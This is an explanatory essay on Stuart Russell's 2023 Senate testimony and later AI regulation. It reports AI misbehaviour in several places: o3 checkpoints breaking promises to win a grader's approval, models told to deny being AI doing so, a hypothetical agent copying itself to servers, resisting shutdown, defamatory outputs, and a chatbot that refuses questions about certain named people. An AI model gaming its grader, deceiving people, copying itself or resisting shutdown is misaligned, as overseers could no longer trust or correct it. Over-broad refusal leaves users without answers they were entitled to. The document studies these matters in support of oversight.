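# Stuart Russell's July 2023 Senate testimony and his proposed rules for AI

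## The hearing of 25 July 2023 and what the three witnesses argued

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. On 25 July 2023 he testified on AI regulation before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Russell asked Congress to give people the right to know when they are dealing with a machine, to ban algorithms that can decide to kill, and to require that AI systems be taken off the market if they behave unacceptably. He also wanted providers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and a federal agency to oversee the technology.

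Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In May the subcommittee had heard Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 21 July, four days before Russell appeared, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies on matters such as security testing and transparency. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted the hearing to move Congress from general principles to enforceable law, and he already leaned towards a new agency, outside testing and licences for high-risk development. Hawley worried more about two or three corporations controlling the technology than about machines escaping control.

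### Russell's diagnosis

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* begins with what "intelligent" means for a machine. Early in the field's history, AI researchers borrowed a definition from philosophy and economics, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives, and the machine pursues them. For example, a programmer defines checkmate for a chess program, and a driver enters a destination in a navigation app. Russell calls this the standard model and notes that control theory and statistics follow it too.

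Problems start when someone gives a machine the wrong objective. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and could no longer eat. If a machine's fixed objective omits something people care about, the machine may sacrifice that thing, and the more competent the machine is, the worse the outcome. A sufficiently capable machine could also block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about its intentions, because these would help it achieve its objective.

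Russell used social media to illustrate the Midas problem. Platforms train recommender algorithms to maximise clicks. An algorithm can get clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Users with extreme tastes are probably more predictable, so an algorithm with no political leaning could still polarise its audience. The example illustrates the problem well, but it is weaker evidence than it sounded at the hearing. Russell told the senators flatly that the algorithms had learned to manipulate users, but the grounds he gave in writing were theoretical analysis, simulations (some from his own group) and common sense. He blamed the platforms for the lack of stronger evidence, and told the senators that one of them had negotiated a research agreement for three years and then backed out.

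Russell argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, make matters worse. A developer trains an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then trains it further to follow instructions. Russell said that people choose each word they write in pursuit of goals, such as selling something, winning office or persuading someone to marry. A system that learns to imitate those choices may also acquire the goals, perhaps many inconsistent ones, with the conversation determining which of them becomes active. He pointed to "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Researchers can examine the billions of adjustable numbers inside such a model but mostly can't interpret them, so nobody could use them to list its goals.

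One strange conversation isn't enough to tell whether a model is pursuing a goal or reproducing the prose of people who have goals. Better evidence now points to a somewhat different source of hidden goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In that stage of training, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's attempts, and the training reinforces whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the developers' intentions behaves identically to one that pursues the grader's approval.

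The researchers therefore separated the two by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty; the other reversed the preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the job. Late in o3's training, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The average tendency to follow the grader's preference also grew across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between them. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the product OpenAI sold.

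This supports Russell's main point that an LLM can acquire an objective its developers did not choose, and that ordinary observation may not reveal it. But the objective here is the grader's approval, which is hardly one of the "all-too-human goals" he had in mind. It looks more like the King Midas problem, because developers reward a stand-in for what they want and get a model that pursues the stand-in. Russell's claim that there is "no way to find out" a model's objectives is also too strong now, since researchers can change a model's beliefs and watch what it does differently, although this method is slow and indirect.

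Russell did not expect danger alone to stop anyone from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. He imagined using such machines to raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would increase world GDP roughly tenfold. He put the present value of that gain at about $14 quadrillion. He did not state the discount rate behind this figure, but even a thousandth of it would far exceed the $20 billion that, by the count he cited, AGI projects raised in the first three months of 2023. He compared the potential gain to a magnet whose pull strengthens as one gets closer. He saw no obvious cure for imitated goals short of abandoning LLMs as the route to AGI, which he thought unlikely with billions of dollars arriving every month.

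Russell's account of what LLMs could not do is now out of date. In 2023 he wrote that they still failed at adding long numbers, despite millions of examples in their training data. He explained that they struggled with complex plans because they pass their input through a fixed number of layers and can't deliberate before answering. He thought that more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to produce AGI, and could not see even the beginnings of a way for LLMs to match a feat like building the observatory that detected gravitational waves. LLMs can now add long numbers and carry out projects that need sustained planning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's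 Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check.

Russell's remark about scaling is harder to judge, because developers did not rely on scale alone. They also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, and current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gets around the limit of a fixed number of layers. The remark may still be right if taken literally, but he never offered it as reassurance. He reminded the senators that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. His case for preparing early did not depend on the weaknesses of 2023 models, and it is stronger if models no longer have them.

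### Bengio's four factors

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued for regulation without relying on any single theory of how AI goes wrong. He grouped the conditions for major harm under four factors: who has access to a powerful system, how well its goals align with what people intend, how much intellectual power it has, and how widely it can act in the world. Governments can reduce the risk by acting on any of the four. They can limit access, just as very few people are allowed to fly a passenger jet. They can also limit what a system controls, since one that runs a building's heating can do far less damage than one that controls weapons.

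Bengio compared alignment to writing a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so a party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose, and the goals people write for machines have the same kind of gaps. In the worst case he described, which requires no malice from anyone, a system may work out that it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to resist. Bengio had also shortened his forecast for human-level AI, from between a few decades and a century to between a few years and a couple of decades. The short end worried him most, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably need more than five years to prepare.

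He asked for licences for the companies and people who handle highly capable systems, for independent audits, and for spending on safety to match spending on capabilities. He acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in a few firms, so he wanted a substantial share of the licence holders bound to public-interest goals. He told the senators that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but did not show how he got the number. He also said that bad actors would ignore the rules. He wanted secure non-profit laboratories to research countermeasures against rogue AI, spread over several countries in case a government in the partnership stopped being democratic.

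Far down his written list, Bengio proposed strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems whose methods carry a known risk of emergent goals. He named reinforcement learning as the method. Developers have since scaled it up massively, as Højmark and colleagues observe, and the proposal reads differently after the o3 experiment.

### Amodei's forecast and the evidence on it

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive and spent most of his time on those two to three years away. His three requests depended on one another. Securing the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on company servers, would protect the American lead and so leave room for strict rules at home. Those rules would require new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release. Public funding for measurement research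 would make the tests meaningful; without it, he told the senators, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the work. Amodei had an obvious commercial interest, and Hawley questioned him about Google's stake in Anthropic. But Amodei also accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

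Amodei's most specific warning concerned biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply the steps in weapons production that can't be found in textbooks or through search engines. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. At the hearing he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for.

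The largest public trial of whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory biology found little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups had the internet, and one also had leading LLMs with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

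The LLM group did get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with an LLM, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine participants finished, so the trial can't rule out a doubling. It also tested complete novices using mid-2025 models, so it doesn't show what a trained person could do with a stronger model.

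Anthropic's own assessments of that question are more worrying. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help, and deployed it under stricter safeguards. A year later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The company thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for the next version, Mythos 5.1.

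Amodei's forecast therefore looks roughly right, and roughly on time, for attackers with money and expertise. Nobody has shown that it holds for novices. The assessments that support it came from his own company, so they call for some caution. The absence of an attack would not disprove the forecast, because it assumed that guardrails would be missing, and Anthropic did build them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked.

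### Common ground, and Russell's list

Such guardrails work only while the developer controls the model. An open-weight model, which everyone at the hearing called "open source", is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei explained that a company hosting its own model can monitor use, cut off a user or change the model, but can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release. He considered the risk from the open models of 2023 fairly limited, but worried about their larger successors. Bengio, a longtime advocate of open source, wanted governments to define which systems are dangerous and have them evaluated before release. Russell compared careless release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and thought whoever releases the model should bear some liability. Bengio and Amodei both granted that openness speeds up science, but nobody on the panel argued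 for releasing the most capable models.

The witnesses also agreed on incident reporting. Blumenthal pointed out that aviation has a system for reporting accidents and failures, while an AI company could keep an alarming failure to itself. He asked whether they would favour a duty to report, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript records all three nodding. Amodei said that many areas of regulation involved important trade-offs but this one did not. Russell added that reporting has to come before recall, the compulsory removal of an AI system from the market after it breaks a rule.

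Recall was one of four proposals in Russell's spoken statement. The others were an absolute right to know whether one is interacting with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings, and a kill switch that must be activated if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. His written testimony also called for licensing of providers, registration of systems, researchers' access to data, labelling standards for machine-generated content, a federal agency, an international coordinating body and support for safety research. Providers would have to show that a system meets safety criteria before deploying it. The kill switch became a termination obligation, meaning a duty to build a working way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it when set conditions arise. He also suggested that computer hardware might one day run only software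 that has a proof of safety.

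## A right to know one faces a machine, and a ban on machine decisions to kill

### What the right covers

Russell devoted one sentence to his proposed right to know in his speech and another in writing. He called the right "absolute" both times but did not define the word. It most naturally means that nobody else's interests can override the right. On this reading, a company could not stay silent on the grounds that disclosure would reduce its sales or that most customers would have guessed anyway. A person could presumably still waive the right, for example by asking a companion app to stay in character.

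This right concerns conversations, though people often confuse it with the labelling of content. Even if a chatbot tells its user that it is a machine, the user can have it write a fake news story, and readers would need a label on the story to know where it came from. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei distinguished watermarks, which are signals that a system's designer embeds so that software can detect machine-made material, from labels, which are notices that people can see. He thought companies could do more about watermarks and Congress more about labels.

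The need for disclosure is better documented now than in 2023. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and then judged which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, at 23%. These participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to identify it, while someone answering a message at work has less reason to check.

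Machines seem less able to pass as human in speech than in text. None of the speech-to-speech systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed a spoken version of the test, in which listeners recognised real human dialogues as human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Younger listeners were better at spotting machines, probably because they had heard more of them. Grandparents may therefore be more easily fooled by scam calls that imitate a grandchild's voice, which Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the witnesses about.

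Asking the machine is also unreliable. Gausen and colleagues asked six models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of standing instructions, ten times each. As plain assistants, most of the models admitted to being AI almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models in text. When the instructions said never to admit being an AI, it fell below 1.5% for all of them. Even when the researchers added a line telling the models always to disclose when asked, the rate under hostile instructions stayed below 25%. These are mostly older models, so the exact rates may not hold today, but whoever deploys a model writes its instructions, and some deployers will want it to pass as human.

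Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone directly asks. This would still allow role-play, and a deployer could not remove it as easily as a label on a screen. They concede that it can't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear their child's cloned voice and a ransom demand. Russell's right to know is stronger because it requires notice at the start, so that even people who don't think to ask will know.

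### Disclosure law and one phone call

The European Union has come close to enacting a right to know when one is dealing with a machine. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they learn by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that they did so. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

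In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking content, as Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports. The law did not delay disclosure by chatbots, and both duties now apply.

The European right has an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and another for cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with a machine. *Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that the second exception depends on what would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission reads this exception strictly in its guidelines, and Reed Smith advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants don't qualify. The guidelines do not bind the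 courts, so a judge could read the exception more loosely.

California's BOT Act is narrower. As passed in 2018, it covers only bots that mislead people online to sell them something or influence their vote. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. It also requires reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

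Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to phone a restaurant and book a table. Under an absolute right to know, the agent must tell whoever answers that it is a machine, and must also tell anyone who takes over the call. This applies even if the customer already knows it is a machine or would prefer it to sound human.

European law reaches nearly the same result. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the Commission's draft guidelines applied the duty to third parties whom an agent contacts, as well as to the person who gave it the task. TrustArc describes the final version as largely consistent with the draft. Under Article 50, the company that provides the agent has this duty to the restaurant, but the customer, as a private person, does not. The company could still argue that the agent's voice is so stilted that anyone would notice, and the failure of speech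 systems in *Human or Machine?* gives that argument some support. A court would then have to decide whether an observant waiter would have noticed despite the noise of the dining room.

An absolute rule avoids that dispute and adds only one short sentence to each call. It would hurt people who depend on such agents, for example because they can't speak, if restaurants learned to hang up on machines. The exemption makes more sense when users have opened the app themselves and almost certainly know they are dealing with a machine, because people stop noticing warnings they see constantly. For calls to strangers, Russell's version is better. The BOT Act as passed would not cover this call, since it applies only online.

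### Labels and a store of outputs

Klobuchar objected that a small "Produced by AI" mark at the end of a fake video of a politician would come too late to help. Russell drew a comparison with credit cards, whose terms lenders used to bury in 14 pages of tiny print until Congress made them put the interest rate and main fees in large type at the front. He said Congress could likewise require a big red frame around every machine-generated image. He went further in his written testimony, asking for rules against depicting real people in fictitious events, with an exception for good-faith satire.

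Text can't be marked with a frame, and Russell admitted that it is very difficult to tell whether a short passage is machine-made if its author wants to hide that. He relayed a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, that AI providers keep an encrypted copy of every output. When someone uploaded text to a platform, the platform could check it against the stored copies without seeing anyone's private conversations.

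The store would catch a long propaganda article that someone pasted in unchanged, but it is much less useful for the short text that prompted the idea. A store of everything chatbots have ever written would contain most ordinary short sentences, so a match would prove little, and changing a few words could defeat an exact comparison. It also depends on the provider keeping a copy, which nobody can guarantee when a person runs an open-weight model at home. Bengio raised the same problem about watermarks at the hearing. He suggested restricting social media accounts to people who have proved their identity, ideally in person. This avoids the need to detect machine-written text but ends anonymous posting, and a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's output.

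Platforms would have to do the checking, but Article 50 does not require it. The European Commission strongly encourages sites that only host other people's content to preserve the marks on it, but the Act does not hold these sites responsible.

Russell spoke frankly about enforcement, telling the senators that companies ignore the federal Do Not Call list so freely that hundreds of billions, possibly a trillion, federal crimes happen every year. The upper figure can't be right, since it would mean about eight illegal calls a day for every American. But the comparison is apt, because a scammer who already ignores one telephone law won't disclose a cloned voice to comply with another, so a disclosure law mainly binds businesses that have something to lose from breaking it.

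Russell has kept the proposal among his main priorities. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) lists the right to know among the policy priorities named at a January 2026 session of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which he leads. According to the same summary, he suggested that it might be acceptable for a system to impersonate a human once a month, but that the acceptable risk of human extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million per year. The right may still be absolute in that nobody is allowed to choose to deceive, but he seems to accept that systems will sometimes fail to honour it.

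### Two wordings of the ban on killing

In his spoken testimony, Russell proposed a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, and singled out those attached to nuclear weapons. His written version extended the ban to civilian life, giving the example of an armed door camera meant to deter intruders. The ban is easy to justify in that case, because American courts have long held property owners liable for spring guns, which shoot trespassers without anyone deciding to fire. Adding facial recognition does not obviously make such a weapon more acceptable.

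He then offered what he called the simplest form of restriction, that no computer may control a physical device designed to inflict physical harm. An inspector could apply this rule without asking what an algorithm "decides", but it bans far too much. It would prohibit guided missiles and even piloted fighters, since new military aircraft, as Blumenthal remarked at the hearing, basically fly on computers.

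The ban is harder to apply to missile defences. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The simplest form of the ban would outlaw the gun, unless "physical harm" means harm to people. The spoken version would allow it, since destroying a missile isn't a decision to kill anyone. But missile defences can also kill people by mistake. In 2003 a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew.

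The simplest form of the rule also doesn't cover a delivery drone with a grenade taped to it, because the drone was not designed for harm. It doesn't cover software that picks the targets while a soldier presses the button each time without checking, either.

### Cheap weapons in very large numbers

Russell made a fuller and better argument about six weeks earlier, in oral evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He used a definition that he attributed to both the United Nations and the United States: weapons that can locate, select and engage human targets without human intervention. That definition excludes a gun that shoots only at missiles. He also set aside autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, which raise different questions, and concentrated on small anti-personnel weapons.

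Russell's main objection to weapons that choose their own targets was that one person could launch as many as they could afford, whereas attacks with piloted drones are limited by the supply of pilots. Tens of thousands of small grenade-carrying quadcopters, or conceivably millions, could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb. They could also select victims by ethnicity, sex or age, and would leave no radioactive wasteland. He expected them to spread as small arms have (roughly 100 million AK-47s are outside government hands) and thought they might cost as little as a landmine, about £6.

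That price looks too low, since small attack drones in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each. But even at $500 apiece, 10,000 of them would cost $5 million, which many armed groups could afford, so the argument doesn't depend on his figure.

Russell wanted to ban the physical weapons and prevent their mass production, because the necessary code was already public and he did not think a treaty could contain it. Human-piloted weapons would need an air gap, a physical separation between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that the computer could fly the weapon but not fire it. This would prevent anyone from making piloted drones autonomous with a software update after inspectors had left. Inspectors would also check that a country had enough piloting stations for its drones.

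### The case against a ban

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons keep soldiers out of danger. Russell called this the "sole ownership fallacy" because it holds only while the other side has no such weapons. That leaves open what a country should do if its enemies will build them regardless, a question Russell acknowledged Western governments would have to face about China. Autonomy also has a practical military advantage, since a drone that finds its own target doesn't need a radio link to a pilot, which an enemy can jam.

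A second argument is that machines could be more precise than people and so kill fewer civilians. Russell replied that this remains to be seen, and that human-piloted drones had caused much more collateral damage than people first understood. He also pointed out that an enemy can print patterns on a tank that make a recognition algorithm classify it as an ostrich, or on a lamppost so that it is classified as a tank. These are good reasons to doubt the claim, but they don't disprove it. Even if testing showed that machines were more precise, that would not weaken his argument about mass attacks, because an attacker could use the same precision to pick out an ethnic group.

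The British government argued that a new treaty was unnecessary because existing humanitarian law already forbids weapons that can't comply with it. In 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, added that it was too soon to ban something "we simply cannot define". Russell thought the problem was Britain's own definition. It reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand higher-level intent, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything that exists. A deeper problem with relying on existing law is that it determines whether an attack is lawful but does little to keep cheap weapons from people who don't care about the law.

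The strongest objection is the difficulty of verification. The committee's chair told Russell that inspectors can count drones but can't easily tell from lines of code how autonomous they are. Russell's answer is the air gap, which would prevent a software update from making a drone autonomous, but someone could still bridge the gap with a wire. Russell also relied on large factories being conspicuous. Russia and Ukraine now build small piloted drones by the million, however, so a large drone factory is no longer evidence of autonomous weapons, and inspectors would have to open the drones to check.

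### Nuclear launch, Geneva and the Pentagon

Russell conceded in his Senate testimony that a general ban seemed politically difficult. He saw a better chance of progress on nuclear weapons, because the United States and China had both stated that AI should not be involved in deciding to launch them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their declaration does not provide for inspections. It is also narrower than Russell's suggestion to keep AI out of the whole launch chain, because it would still allow a president to decide within minutes based on a warning from an AI system.

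Diplomacy on other weapons has moved slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since about 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The United States issued its own declaration on responsible use in February 2023, and Russell remarked that nearly all its requirements, apart from one on nuclear weapons, would apply equally well to making sandwiches. He told the Lords that at the Geneva meeting that May, Turkey's ambassador denied that anyone had ever claimed the country's Kargu drone was autonomous. Russell had kept the original adverts, which said the drone could hit human targets autonomously. Russia had recently been refusing to let civil society groups speak at the talks.

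In August 2023, a month after the Senate hearing and with no treaty in place, the Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The initiative did not in itself commit the United States to machines that choose whom to kill, because a drone can navigate by itself and still leave the decision to fire to a person.

Russell told the Lords that the biggest practical obstacle for a government wanting such weapons was that the most talented AI researchers would refuse to work on them. One supplier, Anthropic, has since sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

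Stellar Moments reports that Russell's association is considering a similar refusal by individuals, through a binding principle on autonomous weapons for its members, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. The Pentagon could still hire people outside the association, whom the principle would not bind.

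## Red lines, recall and a federal agency to enforce them

### Five forbidden behaviours and a duty to switch off

Russell's ban on killing covers a narrow class of machines, but his other prohibitions apply to every AI system on the market. In his written testimony, he said it was unacceptable for a system to copy itself, break into other computers, give guidance on biological or chemical weapons, or defame real people. More tentatively, he added revealing secrets that had ended up in the training data by accident. At the hearing, he gave the example of a company whose staff type confidential information into a chatbot for work. If the developer trains the next version on those conversations, a competitor could learn the secrets by asking the chatbot.

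The White House commitments mentioned several such behaviours, but the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to them. Russell wanted binding rules. He admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude exactly the systems that could cause human extinction. Telling whether a program has copied itself to another machine is much easier. He called his rules necessary but not sufficient, because a system could obey all of them and still do harm.

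Russell took the termination obligation from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, published in 2018. If an AI agent copies itself onto a rented server and starts several helper programs there, Russell's version requires the provider to stop the agent, the copy and the helpers when it detects the copying, using a mechanism it has already shown to work. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal said that Microsoft had proposed something similar under the name "safety brakes". Amodei agreed with the idea. He preferred to catch dangers by testing before release, but he expected the tests to be wrong at least once.

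A provider can easily switch off its own servers, but it may have no access to a stranger's computer that its agent has broken into, and the owner may not know that a copy is running there. In practice, the obligation is mostly a duty to watch systems closely enough to stop them before a copy reaches an outside computer.

### Recall as a way to pay for safety research

A recall would start with a violation, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent. The provider would report the violation, take the system off the market immediately and possibly pay a fine. It could bring the system back only after demonstrating that the system will never do the same thing again.

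Russell's main argument for recalls was about money. He told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds most fields of American science. (The investment figure in his written testimony works out to closer to $7 billion a month.) No government agency could match that spending, so he wanted to redirect some of it. A company that may go out of business if it can't get its product back on sale has a strong reason to find out how its systems work, or to redesign them so that it can.

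This is a good argument as long as companies believe the threat and regulators hear about the violations. The second condition is harder to meet, because if every report leads to a recall, a company has a reason not to report violations or even look for them. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by giving pilots who promptly report their own mistakes some protection from penalties. Russell did not discuss this kind of protection. A regulator could offer it for near misses and reserve recall for serious violations and for companies that hide them.

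Some American states now require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. But California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that broke into another company's computers but hurt no one could violate Russell's rule without triggering that part of the law.

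### How many false accusations are too many

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If it produced only one defamatory falsehood a week for every 10 million users, that would be 120 a week, or more than 6,000 a year. Even if OpenAI made the system a hundred times more reliable, there would still be about one a week. If a single case triggers a recall, and the company must show that there will never be another, ChatGPT would be off the market permanently.

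Russell might accept that. He told the senators that it was "no excuse" for developers to say that LLMs have no notion of truth, and he wrote of safety criteria in general that if providers can't meet them, "so be it". But newspapers occasionally defame people, and nobody closes them permanently for it. Even nuclear regulators, whom Russell often cites as a model, set a tolerable accident rate above zero. Someone would have to choose such a rate for defamation and decide how to measure it when most conversations are private. A zero limit makes more sense for self-replication, where a single case suggests that the developer has lost control.

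A strict rule could also lead developers to comply crudely. The victims of false accusations whom Russell mentioned included an Australian mayor and an American law professor. By late 2024, journalists had found that ChatGPT broke off when asked about either by name. That prevents defamation, but it also stops voters from asking about a politician.

Russell also cited a defamation suit by the American radio host Mark Walters, which was still pending in 2023. Walters sued after a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint. ChatGPT told Riehl that the complaint accused Walters of defrauding the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the case and nobody had accused him of anything like that, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains.

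Walters lost on 19 May 2025, in what was apparently the first suit over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The Georgia court gave three independent reasons. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. The other two reasons, according to OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn, were that Walters could not show even negligence, partly because OpenAI works hard to warn users about false output, and that he could not recover damages.

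The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to settle much, but he points out that if warnings to users are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such suits. Russell had already objected to this kind of warning in his testimony, arguing that OpenAI's advice to avoid high-stakes uses puts the burden on users, who may not care about risks to others. That is a good objection in defamation cases, because the person whose reputation suffers never agreed to the warning and probably never saw it. But Russell's own rule is too strict, since it would require a recall over a statement that its only reader did not believe.

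### Red lines after 2023

The later campaign for red lines, behaviours that no AI system may show whatever its benefits, mostly dropped defamation. Russell helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024 participants in Beijing, including Russell and Bengio, signed a statement with five red lines. The statement kept self-replication, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, and added seeking power and deceiving developers or regulators. It also set thresholds, such as limiting the line on cyberattacks to those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

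Russell's 2023 rules were about what a system does, but several red lines in the Beijing statement are about what a system is able to do, such as copy itself without human approval. A developer can test for an ability before release, whereas a recall happens only after the forbidden behaviour occurs. But banning the ability would also forbid a model that could copy itself and reliably never does, and more models will have that ability as they become better programmers.

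In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Russell's centre at Berkeley helped organise. It asked governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left the list to governments, which made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest part, choosing the red lines. With less than a month to go, no such agreement appears close.

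### Recalling a product that lives on a server

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, liked the idea of recall but had seen many consumers ignore recalls. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce them. His concern about ignored recalls hardly applies to an AI model on its developer's servers, because the company can switch the model off for everyone at once, whereas owners of cars and pressure cookers have to bring them back.

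Open-weight models are harder to recall than cars, because a recall order would do little beyond stopping further downloads from official sites. Russell wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it, and then to whoever released that model. He also thought that warnings should not free that party from liability. He compared it to a uranium seller, who could not escape responsibility with a label advising customers not to keep more than three ounces in one place.

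Liability would make a large American company think harder before releasing dangerous weights. It would do less to deter developers with few assets, or Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models and from which American courts would struggle to collect damages. Tracing output to a model is also difficult, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model until its output no longer resembles the original's. A legislature would also have to define "ripe for misuse", Russell's phrase for what should attract liability, narrowly enough that a university could release a small research model without fearing ruinous damages.

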